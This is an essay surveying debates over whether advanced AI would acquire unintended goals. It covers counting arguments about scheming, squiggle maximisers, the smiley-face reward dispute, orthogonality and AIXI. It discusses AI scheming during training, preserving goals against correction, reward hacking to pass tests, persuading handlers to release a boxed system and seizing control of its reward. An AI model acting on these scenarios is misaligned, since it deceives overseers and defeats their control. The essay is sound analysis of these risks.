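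If a network has an internal objective, it uses that objective to choose what to do, while training uses the reward to adjust the network. Training responds only to the network's behaviour, so it cannot distinguish between two objectives that produce the same behaviour in every training example. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might like moving its arm in smooth patterns, seeing bright colours, or getting approving looks from the owner. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a machine clever enough to arrange its own surroundings.

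The barn example shows that training leaves room for several objectives. It doesn't show that a network will have an explicit objective, or that the objective would govern everything the system does. Belrose and Pope (2024) dispute the second assumption in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for a number of possible operation plans, scores each plan for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. Its internal objective is to avoid lawsuits. Because it learned to score plans from historical records, they would expect a search through vastly more plans to find one that exploits a quirk of the scoring, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They would not expect the system to blackmail the managers into cancelling surgery or to hack its own server.

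This is a good reason to doubt that an internal objective must lead to cunning plans, but a weaker reason to think the result would be what anyone wanted. A hospital that cleans for ever and treats nobody is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's story, in which a strong search finds something worthless that scores well. Unlike the hospital's managers, who could ignore the plan, people might not be able to ignore a superintelligence.

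### The analogy with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a process that selects for one thing has already produced minds that want something else. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also in the supplement to their book, begins with squirrels. A squirrel that wanted only to pass on its genes could store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring, but only if its brain understood how winter, eating and mating are connected. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive winters before such a brain could have evolved, so natural selection favoured those with an urge to hide nuts. The urge helps squirrels survive, although they seem to lose more than 70% of what they hide.

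Humans evolved to like certain flavours because, for our ancestors, those flavours went along with nutrition, and nutrition helped them have children. Their descendants learned to make food that is tastier than anything in nature and bad for them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to find the same kind of shortcut, because it strengthens whatever most easily improves behaviour. A chatbot rewarded when users like its answers may acquire an urge to flatter them instead of the wish to help that its developers hoped for, and it may keep flattering a user who is losing touch with reality.

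Most people also pass up opportunities to spread their genes, and hardly anyone donates sperm. Yudkowsky and Soares once asked people online whether they would pay a dollar to have a million children born, each with one of their chromosomes. Only about 51% of more than 1,500 respondents said yes. Yudkowsky and Soares equate the offer with having 21,739 children, because a person has 46 chromosomes, but a parent passes on only 23 to each child, so it is equivalent to about 43,000. They advise against taking the poll too seriously, since the offer came from a "shady superbeing" and many of the respondents follow Yudkowsky on Twitter.

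The analogy shows that good results in training do not guarantee the intended goal. It can't show how often the goal will differ, because evolution is only one process and differs from gradient descent in many ways. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the book, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an extended metaphor in place of clear premises and a theory that data could refute. The objection is partly fair, because they predict that the goal will be strange but not what it will be, so almost any strange behaviour would seem to confirm the prediction. A long run of powerful systems whose good behaviour held up in new situations would count against it, but they think building such systems to find out would be too dangerous.

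Other writers draw the opposite lesson from evolution. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, discusses Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun's 2019 argument that selfishness and the urge to dominate come from natural selection, so machines that people design have no reason to share them. This may be true, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares. They expect a machine to have odd drives of its own, rather than ones inherited from animals, and to take resources because resources would help satisfy those odd drives.

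### Selective breeding and the choice of data

A breeder has much more control than natural selection does. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training is closer to breeding because developers decide what their systems encounter, as breeders shape their animals' environment. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection before the book came out. He thought that humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely turn out that way, at least within the current range of human abilities. If the cleverest of these friendly humans carefully continued the programme, it might not fail until their abilities were far beyond that range.

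A MIRI employee, speaking for himself, replied on LessWrong with the example of tigers. Deer can't easily tell orange from green, so to them a tiger blends into the forest. Natural selection made tigers hard for deer to see but left them bright orange to us, because that colour didn't help deer spot them. Developers may likewise select for the behaviour they can observe and leave everything else free to vary. Dog breeders started with an animal they knew fairly well and still ended up with pugs that have trouble breathing, and the developers of a neural network start with something far less familiar.

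One critic of this reply argued that developers are better placed than breeders. They can specify billions of examples of the output they want for a given input, and language models have learned excellent English this way, which nobody could breed into a dog. The critic also thought networks tend to learn the simplest pattern that fits their examples, so features nobody selects for do not vary freely. But both sides accepted that developers may not know which examples to choose. The critic expected this problem to get worse once AIs train other AIs on data they generate too fast for people to check.

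The breeding analogy seems to fit present training better, and it weakens the inference from evolution considerably. Under this analogy, the optimist has to show that the training examples cover the situations that matter. The hardest situation to include is one in which the machine could actually overpower the people who train it. Trainers can stage imitations, but a capable machine might notice the difference. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the book's supplement, makes the related point that present chatbots would usually be helpful whether they deeply wanted to help or had stranger drives that coincide with helping under ordinary conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore look for evidence in unusual cases.

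### Can we count the possible goals?

Some people reach the same conclusion without an analogy. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes their usual argument. A superintelligence could end up with any of a vast number of possible goals, and only a tiny fraction of them are compatible with our survival. Unless we have good reason to think that training favours those goals, we should expect the superintelligence to end up with one of the others.

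Belrose and Pope object to a version of the argument about scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to pursue a different goal later. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a long report on scheming, had suggested that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, while an honest system would need a fairly specific one. In that sense there are "more" possible schemers, so training should produce one, other things being equal. Belrose and Pope answer that, by the same reasoning, neural networks would never learn anything beyond their training examples.

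Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs of such numbers, and 19,999 possible sums. The network trained on 992 problems. Even if we fix the right answers to those, the number of ways to fill in the rest is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

which has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these ways get most of the remaining sums wrong. If training picked one evenly, the network would have no real chance of learning to add, yet it did generalise to problems outside the training set.

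Networks can represent the bad solutions, so an inability to do so doesn't explain why training avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on examples outside the training set. These networks got nearly everything right in training but did no better than chance on new cases. They were also close to the good networks that ordinary training finds, so gradient descent passes near many bad solutions and reliably avoids them.

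Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally probable if we have no reason to favour any of them. The answer then depends on how we divide up the possibilities. We could give scheming a probability of one half because it either happens or doesn't, or a much higher one by listing every goal a schemer might have. They conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. That figure does not cover systems that learn a wrong goal and pursue it openly.

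Defenders of the counting argument replied that we should count the network settings that produce each goal, and that simpler goals have more of them. Suppose a network stores its goal in 30 bits, each a 0 or a 1. A goal that takes 10 bits to write down leaves the other 20 free, so 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings produce it. A goal that takes 20 bits leaves only 10 free, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings produce it. Now suppose the intended goal takes 10 bits, and a thousand rivals that fit the training equally well take 20 bits each. Counting goals gives the intended one a chance of 1 in 1,001. Counting settings raises that chance to about 51%, because the intended goal has 1,048,576 settings and its rivals have 1,024,000 in total.

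The chance would be about 99.9% with rivals of 30 bits each, but only about 3% with rivals of 15 bits. So the corrected argument does not imply that networks can't learn to add, since addition is simple compared with most ways of filling in the table. But it can't be applied to goals until somebody says which goals are simple for a neural network to represent. Some defenders think human values would be complex on any reasonable measure. One sceptic asked why the same pessimism would not also rule out image recognition and helpful chatbots, which work because training so often generalises as people want.

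Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, answered that a network that only adds numbers cannot be doing so as a means to some other goal. But a machine that understood its situation could have almost any goal and still give the right answers in training, because doing so would help it survive until it could pursue that goal. Training would then not eliminate odd goals. He also thought that a design in which the goal comes from leftover random values in memory could be very simple, even if most of the resulting goals took a long time to describe.

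Byrnes's reply depends on the machine being able to scheme while its goal is still forming. He agreed that without this possibility, counting would provide negligible evidence of doom. He also accepted that scheming takes more computation than honesty, since a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and that this makes scheming less likely, though perhaps very slightly. It therefore matters which goal a system learns before it can scheme, because it will then have reason to protect a decent goal or hide a bad one.

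Belrose and Pope would go further and deny that a system has a precise goal hidden behind its behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about frogs. Where small black dots are usually flies, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots do equally well, so natural selection seems unable to choose between them. Belrose and Pope answer that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave suitably in the situations they are likely to meet, and that training has the same task. This is reasonable for frogs in their usual pond, but Yudkowsky is concerned with a pond full of black dots that are not flies, where it would matter a great deal which of the two frogs we had.

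### Why the end point might be tiny

Even if the machine has a goal that nobody chose, none of this explains why the best way to satisfy it would be to fill the universe with tiny squiggles.

Suppose the machine scores one point for every object of a certain kind. The number it can make is its supply of matter divided by the mass of each object, so lighter objects give a higher score. A thousandth of the Earth, or 6 × 10²⁴ grams, would make 6 × 10²⁴ objects of one gram each. A molecule of 500 carbon atoms weighs about 10⁻²⁰ grams. If such a molecule also counted, the same matter would yield 6 × 10⁴⁴ points. The machine would therefore make as many as it could of the smallest object that counts. Yudkowsky compares this to buying biscuits for a dollar each rather than a hundred thousand dollars each, which leaves more money for other pleasures.

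The calculation assumes that each object adds to the score independently of the others. If each new copy counted for half as much as the last, further copies would soon add almost nothing, and the machine would score higher by making a variety of things. The calculation would also fail for a goal that depended on how things fit together over a large area. Many goals might have such features, and the argument so far gives no reason to think that training would avoid them.

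Yudkowsky doesn't insist that the squiggles would be small. In a LessWrong discussion, he said that the machine might build giant mechanical clocks, or nickel shapes as big as a solar system. His argument depends only on the result being worthless even to someone with very broad sympathies. When asked how often an uncontrolled superintelligence would care mainly about small squiggles, he guessed odds of one to three, a 25% chance. He had never considered the question before, and thought the guess might be off by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. Applying two orders of magnitude to the odds gives a range from about 0.3% to 97%, so the guess is not very informative.

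Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has a more general argument for squiggles. He starts from the idea that intelligence involves compression, as when a few laws of physics account for a huge number of observations. A system has to represent both its goals and its beliefs, so if growing intelligence makes its representations simpler, its goals should get simpler too. He suggests that the simplest goals resemble squiggle-maximising, which values some very low-level pattern equally wherever it occurs. He presents this as a case for taking squiggle maximisers seriously, but admits that he can't rigorously justify its starting point.

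Ngo also replaced simplicity with what he calls systematicity, meaning roughly that a few simple, high-level ideas explain many lower-level ones. He made the change because knowledge that is too compressed is slow to use, which is why chemists don't work out every reaction from fundamental physics. A park ranger who learns about evolution still remembers the facts about individual animals, but the theory organises them. Ngo expects goals to undergo the same process as beliefs, partly because an agent with many conflicting goals needs a way to settle the conflicts. Moral philosophers do something similar when they test their principles on strange cases and look for a simpler rule that covers them all.

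A reader objected that a simpler description of a goal need not be a simpler goal. Suppose an AI wants to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers one to ten. When it becomes cleverer, it realises that it wants an even number. The description is shorter, but the AI will make the same choices as before. Ngo replied with the case of someone who wants to reach the edge of the Earth and then learns that the Earth is round. To keep that exact goal, this person would have to keep in mind a whole imaginary world in which the Earth is flat and all the photographs from space are fakes. It would be more natural to adopt a similar, simple goal, such as going into space.

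Ngo's reply works well for goals that rest on a false belief. It does not apply to the even numbers example, where better understanding leaves the goal intact. He thinks vague concepts are also under pressure to change, though less strongly. A machine that cared about air would have to decide whether a slightly different mixture of nitrogen and oxygen still counted, and might find it easier to care about gases in general. The idea that enough of these small changes would lead to squiggles is a conjecture.

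Other readers pointed out that cleverer creatures seem to have more complicated goals. A dog wants more kinds of things than a single-celled paramecium does, and a great mathematician wants to prove theorems that most people cannot understand. Systematicity answers part of this objection, because a complicated set of goals can still be well organised. But such a set might include friendship, music and mathematics, so the revised argument supports squiggles less strongly than the original did. Another reader doubted that goals about the layout of the universe would be simple for an AI that only turns digital inputs into digital outputs.

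Ngo names two forces that could stop the process. People will try to prevent it with methods besides better rewards, such as inspecting the network's internals, and the machine may try to prevent it too. If Bostrom is right that agents protect their final goals, a machine that valued something complicated would have a reason to resist any simplification that lost part of it. So someone who relies on both arguments has to assume that the goal becomes very simple before the machine can protect it.

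A wrongly learned goal could also stay much closer to human life. Language models first learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and developers commonly limit how far later training can move them from that starting point, so goals about approval, conversation or obedience seem more likely than goals about molecules. One contributor to LessWrong's discussion of squiggles argued that human values may be very rare among all possible minds but much more common among minds that resemble ours. Yudkowsky said he would not be shocked if a machine's goals turned out far more complicated than a human's.

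A goal can be about people without being good for them. Mink keeps people in cages, and AI Frontiers describes a machine that drugs people so that they will express happiness. But some wrongly learned goals might be partly good. If a machine cared about real friendships between real people, along with a few things we find pointless, it would not have the goal its designers intended, but the future it made would still be worth something.

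## The case that an intelligent machine would see what was meant

In both versions of the paperclip story, a machine becomes clever enough to overpower humanity and then does something any of its designers would have told it not to do. Many people find this absurd. They think a machine that understood the world so well would also understand what a request for paperclips meant, and would know that nobody wanted people killed to make them.

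Yudkowsky's wording sometimes invited this reaction. In May 2003, he was arguing with Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin about who should control powerful AIs. He thought that people who tried to build one for selfish ends would probably destroy themselves, because "the AI would not hear what they thought they had said", which sounds as if the machine would misunderstand its instructions. But in the same message he says that what scares him is somebody getting the definitions wrong, which would be the programmers' mistake. Unlike a misunderstanding, a wrong definition would not obviously be fixed by greater intelligence.

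### A nanny with a dopamine drip

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, discusses a machine whose programmers tell it to maximise human happiness. In one version, it puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. In another, it rewires people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. We would doubt the sanity of anyone who seriously proposed such a plan, so he finds it odd to call a machine that proposes one superintelligent.

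Loosemore blames these stories on a picture of AI in which a machine stores statements about the world, derives new ones by logical rules, and maximises a utility function. People who tell the stories assume that the machine never questions a conclusion it has reached. Yet a superintelligence would know that its information might be out of date, that its probabilities might be wrong, and that it sometimes has to cut a search short. For the dopamine story to make sense, the machine must reply that it doesn't care when its programmers tell it that the plan goes against their intentions and must come from a design error. Loosemore thinks no coherent mind could know that its reasoning is fallible and act as if it weren't.

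A reader answered this in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, part of a LessWrong discussion, by saying that Yudkowsky does not expect the machine to be certain of its conclusions or to ignore protests. It would listen and understand that its programmers now thought its goal was a mistake, but it would carry on because nobody had programmed it to want what they wanted. This seems a good answer to the charge of contradiction. Evidence could correct a mistaken belief about whether dopamine will raise the machine's score. But its utility function is not a belief about what the programmers wanted, so learning that they wanted something else does not prove it false.

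Loosemore has a better argument about design. He would build a system in which many simple units adjust to one another to satisfy as many weak constraints as they can, where each constraint counts but can be outweighed by others. He thinks human minds work this way, so about seven billion such systems existed when he wrote, while nobody had built a logical machine with general abilities close to a human's. Because the system would weigh every plan against a great deal of context, one badly worded goal could not ruin it. He expects a logical machine to notice the flaw in its own design and rebuild itself in this way. The abstract of his conference paper says this would make the machine safe, but *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the version on LessWrong, says only "(probably) safer".

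How much protection the constraints give depends on whether they fail separately. Suppose ten constraints each have a 10% chance of missing what is wrong with a disastrous plan. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

0.1¹⁰ = one in ten billion.

If all ten constraints rely on the same idea of what people want, and that idea has a 10% chance of being wrong in the way that matters, the chance that they all fail together is about 10%. Constraints that a machine learned from the same training could easily share a fault. Human minds are also mixed evidence, since a good con artist cheats people by understanding exactly what they want.

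### The smiling faces

The argument between Hibbard and Yudkowsky is more useful because it concerned an actual proposal. In 2001, Hibbard suggested that designers should protect people by choosing what an AI is rewarded for instead of giving it rules of conduct. The reward would come from human happiness. Trainers would teach the AI to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and its way of recognising it would then stay fixed.

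Yudkowsky asked whether a network that had learned to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If it did, a superintelligence that got its reward from this network might fill the galaxy with molecular smileys. The fault might not show during development, when the AI could not yet build such things.

Hibbard replied that the story was inconsistent, because its AI was intelligent enough to rule the world but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human being. In an email exchange in June 2006, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell them apart, since any two different pictures are different strings of 0s and 1s, and a computer only has to compare them. But he doubted that the AI would *classify* them as its designers hoped.

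Yudkowsky's example starts with fifteen labelled items. Three are human smiles, which count as happiness, and the other twelve are dogs, cats, boats and a car, which do not. Eighteen new items follow, including two human smiles and three smileys. The AI's designers want it to pick out only the human smiles, but a rule that also picks out the smileys fits the original items just as well, and nothing in the new items shows which rule is right. Yudkowsky thought extra computing power would not help, because a planet-sized network with the same examples could make the same mistake.

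Hibbard answered that people classify things similarly enough to understand one another, and that practically everyone agrees that a smiley is not a human. He argued that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do. He had made a similar proposal in 2004, in which an AI would learn what happiness is from people's agreement with its judgements and then be rewarded for producing happiness in that sense. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would come back, because the AI might count tiny molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

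Hibbard's charge of inconsistency fails if the AI has two parts that learn separately. One part recognises happiness and produces the score, while the other models the world and makes plans. If the designers freeze the first part and let the second go on learning, the planner can correctly distinguish a smiley from a happy person and still predict that the frozen part will score the smiley as one. Hibbard's 2001 proposal had such a frozen part. He had withdrawn that feature by 2006, though he was not convinced that it must lead to disaster. His later design is harder to fault, because the AI's concept of happiness would improve along with the rest of its knowledge. It would still go wrong if the AI could get a higher score by tampering with the people who taught it.

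Even correct classification would not be enough. As Yudkowsky pointed out in a later paper that Loosemore quotes, an AI that excluded every fake would still produce as many smiling human faces as the available matter allowed.

Hibbard's own precautions also suggest that a machine's intelligence cannot do all the work. He wanted the AI to average people's happiness, so that it would gain nothing simply by changing how many people there were, and to count the dead as maximally unhappy. Suppose one person's happiness is 2 and another's is 8, on a scale from −10 to 10. Their average is 5. If the dead drop out of the calculation, killing the first person raises the average to 8. If the dead count as −10, it lowers the average to

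(−10 + 8) / 2 = −1.

This rule closes the loophole, but somebody had to think of it. An AI that automatically understood what Hibbard meant by happiness would not have needed it.

### How much the designers' wishes would count

The standard reply to the misreading objection is that a machine can know what its designers meant and have no reason to do it. Suppose a machine can make 1,000 paperclips from wire in the store cupboard or a million from the cars in the car park. It is 99% sure that its designers would be happy with the first plan and equally sure that they would object to the second. If it counts only paperclips, it takes the cars because they yield more. Its beliefs about what the designers want don't affect that choice unless they are able to stop it.

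Now suppose the machine scores 1 for doing what its designers meant and 0 for anything else. The wire plan has an expected score of 0.99 and the car plan 0.01, so it leaves the cars alone. A more intelligent machine might be 99.99% sure of both judgements, but that would not change what either machine does. The choice depends on the utility function, so the reply works for any machine whose utility function leaves out the designers' wishes.

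Loosemore suggests adding code that would check the machine's goals against what the programmers say they intended. He notes that Yudkowsky thought this an extremely good idea but warned that a machine that maximised its programmers' satisfaction might do it by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check before it acts would rewire anybody without checking first.

Each of them is right about a different design. If the machine is built to maximise approval, rewiring its programmers' brains may be the most efficient way to get it. If it must instead get approval before every act, it needs the programmers' permission to rewire them, and they will refuse. The second design looks much safer, but its designers would have to say what counts as interfering with the check. Rewiring brains obviously counts, but a slightly misleading summary of the plan might also get a yes,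 and it is harder to write a rule against that.

A superintelligence could work out exactly what "do what we mean" means, but programmers would also have to build that instruction into an earlier, less capable version. If they got it slightly wrong, the later version would understand their mistake but, by Bostrom's argument about goal preservation, would have a reason not to correct it.

Bostrom suggested in 2003 that the machine could tell us what we intended, so that we would not always have to define a goal in detail. It could also estimate how we would judge an outcome if we had better memories and a very long time to think. He thought this would reduce the danger from careless wording, but added that it was no excuse for complacency about the machine's first goal.

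His caution was right, because the proposal assumes that the machine wants to help. If someone asked a paperclip maximiser what they had meant, it would give whichever answer led to the most paperclips. A machine that already cared about people would have a reason to answer honestly, and could correct much of the confusion in their requests. The designers might try to get the machine's advice safely by keeping it on an isolated computer and letting it communicate only in text. Bostrom doubted that this would contain a superintelligence, because it might persuade its handlers to let it out.

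### Two senses of "intelligence"

Some philosophers think the argument for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises, but think each is true of a different kind of intelligence. An AI beyond human control would need general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal.

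Müller and Cannon then try using one sense of "intelligence" for both premises. If that sense is general intelligence, an AI with more of it than people have should be able to reflect on its goals and sometimes change them, as people do, and the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. If it is instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the AI would be dangerous. A chess program plays superbly but has no information about its electricity supply. To threaten anybody, it would have to consider things outside the game, like an adult who lets a child win because the point is for both of them to enjoy it. Müller and Cannon think that an AI able to step back in this way could also question whether winning mattered so much.

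They consider an imaginary successor to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In the usual story, the successor can realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They find it arbitrary to assume that it could realise all this but not that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it should avoid stabbing people because it hurts them.

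The mathematician Olle Häggström denies that there is a line between instrumental and general intelligence. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that a machine can think about a claim such as "keeping a promise is better than breaking it" without accepting it. It can also think about whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence makes it less likely to believe so. If "better" means "leads to more victories at Go", the claim about promises is false when keeping the promise and breaking it lead to the same number of victories.

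A paperclip maximiser could likewise consider whether it ought to preserve ecosystems instead. But it would have to compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it would nearly always keep the one it has, as Bostrom argued. Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds, but promises to maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine takes up conservation. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

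The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that such a machine would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

Häggström successfully answers the charge of ambiguity. A machine can plan broadly enough to notice its off switch without being willing to give up its final goal, so instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. But his answer to Lindenfors is true by definition, so it is no evidence about which of the two machines we are likely to build. Humans are one example of a general intelligence whose goals change on reflection. Häggström suggests this may come from confusion about what our final goals are, and compares the machine's single-mindedness to that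 of an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. A machine that got its goals from training might be as confused as we are, and reflection could then change its goals, though not necessarily for the better.

Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could still do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Would better reasoning bring better values?

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover moral truths much as it would discover physical ones, and give up making paperclips. Bostrom agreed in 2003 that a superintelligence would be better at ethics than people are, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning. Müller and Cannon read Kant as making the further claim that more rational beings are also more strongly motivated to act morally.

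Yudkowsky rejects that last step. In 2016 he challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which of Yudkowsky's premises about AI he denied. One of them was that "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it.

For moral truth to save us from a paperclip maximiser, there must be moral truths, the machine must find them, they must move it strongly enough to override its goal, and they must favour keeping us alive. Someone who gave each of these an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, would put the chance of all four at

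0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

The last condition is not trivial. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best ethical outcome, although they don't advocate that position.

The third condition is probably the hardest to establish. Häggström considers possible objective meanings of "bad", such as breaking more of the Ten Commandments or reducing the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The Go machine could agree that killing everybody would be bad in both these senses and still have no reason to refrain. A realist therefore has to say that real moral facts are different, and that they motivate any mind that understands them. We can't settle this by observing humans, because all humans have much the same emotional makeup. Häggström admits that moral realism leaves part of the question open.

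People can also make too much of the orthogonality thesis. Caplan agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs are not automatically nice, but thought this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature is. He did think there was a serious chance that AIs would be dangerously nasty, but only because many governments would build nasty ones on purpose. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly criticises people who defend the thesis only as a claim about what is possible and then treat hostile AI as likely. The criticism is fair wherever people do this.

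Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, expects intelligence and values to go together for a different reason. He argues that language models learn from human writing, and so pick up human values along with human knowledge. He does not claim that all minds converge on moral truth and, like Zador and LeCun, he thinks natural selection gave living things drives that machines need not share.

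Heylighen adds that intelligence without values would be helpless, because it could not tell what was relevant. Even someone buying an ordinary product might care about price, safety, beauty, reliability and other criteria. If there are 24 criteria, and a product either meets or fails each one, there are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible combinations. The wider world has far too many possibilities for any computer to evaluate. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, and that the real challenge is to make sure they apply the ethical values they have learned.

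His argument shows that a capable machine needs some way of ignoring what is irrelevant, but not that it needs to be kind. A paperclip maker would have to pay attention to the supply of wire, but it could ignore the beauty of the landscape. It also wouldn't have to evaluate every possibility, since Yudkowsky's bounded maximiser compares only the options it has examined. Human writing contains instructions for fraud as well as advice on friendship, so a model that learned from all of it would know about many values without necessarily acting on the best ones.

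### What language models change

When Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued, no machine understood what people meant by "happy". Today's language models do, at least in ordinary conversation. A model asked how to make more paperclips will give advice about machinery and suppliers, and will assume that the request doesn't justify killing people. It will also answer no if asked whether filling the galaxy with tiny smileys would make people happy. Hibbard was right that a machine could learn to classify such things much as people do, without a written definition. Loosemore was also right to doubt that the first machines with broad abilities would be rigid logical ones, because language models spread their knowledge over very many connections that mean little individually. The story of a machine that destroys the world by taking a request too literally is much less plausible than it was in 2003.

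Language models also ease the problem of timing. They learn from human writing first, so developers who want a model to do what people mean can start with one that already has a fairly good idea of what people mean. Building on this idea in training is presumably easier than creating it from nothing.

But Hibbard expected an AI to agree with people only where people agree with one another. A superintelligence might have to decide whether a computer simulation of a person counts as a person, or whether changing what people want is a legitimate way to satisfy them. Most people who ask for human happiness have no settled view on either question, so even a machine that understood their request perfectly could not infer from it what to do.

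A model may also understand a request and still not carry it out. Suppose a user asks for a program and supplies some tests for it to pass. The user obviously wants a program that works. If the model cannot write one, it can admit this, or it can write something that passes the tests and does nothing else. The second is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. The model may understand the request equally well in both cases, and understanding people better would also help it predict what they will fail to check. It could correctly say what the user wanted in either case, so researchers have to watch what it does. Some of their experiments have caught models acting against intentions they evidently understood.

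## Whether an optimiser must be conscious to be dangerous

A model that cheats to pass a user's tests may understand the user perfectly and feel nothing. Yudkowsky assumed from the start that a machine could be dangerous without feelings. In the March 2003 Extropians thread that contains his earliest known mention of paperclips, he gave AIXI-tl, a mathematical design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as an example of a machine that would be "superhumanly effectual, unalterably hostile, and nonsentient".

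People who ask whether a dog is conscious may want to know whether it understands what it is doing, whether it knows that it exists, or whether it feels lonely when its owner goes out. *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, separates these questions. A superintelligence would have to understand a great deal and would need a detailed model of itself to improve its own design. The dispute is about whether it would also have feelings, or subjective experience. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could function without subjective experience, but they don't base the book's argument on that guess.

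### A superhuman agent in one line

AIXI, the basic design behind AIXI-tl, is a rule for acting in a world that the agent knows nothing about in advance. At each step the agent receives an observation and a number, its reward, and then acts. To choose an action, it considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. It rules out the programs that don't fit the past, and it trusts short programs more than long ones, so that each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. It then works out how much reward each plan would earn under each remaining program. The score of a plan p is

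Score(p) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(p, q)

The sum covers every program q that fits the past. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), and R(p, q) is the total reward plan p would earn, up to a chosen end date, if q were running the world. A plan can include responses to observations the agent hasn't made yet. AIXI takes the first step of the plan with the highest score, observes what happens, and repeats the whole calculation.

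Suppose only two programs fit the past, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the shorter one counts four times as much. Plan A would earn 5 under the shorter program and nothing under the longer one. Plan B would earn 3 and 10. The scores are

A: 5/1,024 + 0/4,096 = 20/4,096

B: 3/1,024 + 10/4,096 = 22/4,096

AIXI chooses B, although A does better under the likelier program.

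Nobody can build AIXI, because it needs infinite computing power. Yudkowsky (2015) compares it to the perfect rolling sphere in a physics lesson, which doesn't exist but which students must understand before tackling anything more complicated. AIXI-tl limits the length of the programs (l) and their running time (t), but it's still far too slow to be practical, since there are more than 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits.

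An agent like AIXI has no feelings about people, so any hostility would have to come from pursuing its reward. People control that reward and could stop it, so an agent that plans far enough ahead would earn more by taking control of the reward from them. AIXI differs slightly from a paperclip maximiser because, if people rewarded it for each paperclip, it would do just as well by feeding itself the same reward without making paperclips.

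The rule contains no step at which the agent feels anything. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that planning and prediction don't require consciousness in any obvious way. They acknowledge that some of the programs AIXI considers are so large that they amount to whole universes, which may contain conscious inhabitants if computation can produce experience. But these inhabitants don't choose AIXI's actions.

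They also imagine a time machine that acts at random, then resets the past and tries again unless a particular outcome has occurred. If the outcome has a one in a trillion chance on each attempt, the machine needs a trillion attempts on average. It then looks like a brilliant planner, although it hasn't thought or felt anything.

Both examples work by brute force, so they show only that choosing effective actions doesn't by definition involve experience. A real machine can't try everything and has to take shortcuts, and AIXI doesn't rule out the possibility that the best shortcuts involve experience.

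### Searle's argument

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought that a machine without consciousness was nothing to fear. His October 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in The New York Review of Books relied on a thought experiment he had published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with English instructions for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in messages, and he follows the instructions and passes out sensible replies without understanding a word. Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position.

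The argument in the review runs roughly as follows.

1. A superintelligent computer would be a danger by itself only if it had a real motive to destroy us.
2. Only something conscious can have real motives.
3. Running a program does not make a computer conscious.
4. So superintelligent computers will not rise up and kill us by themselves.

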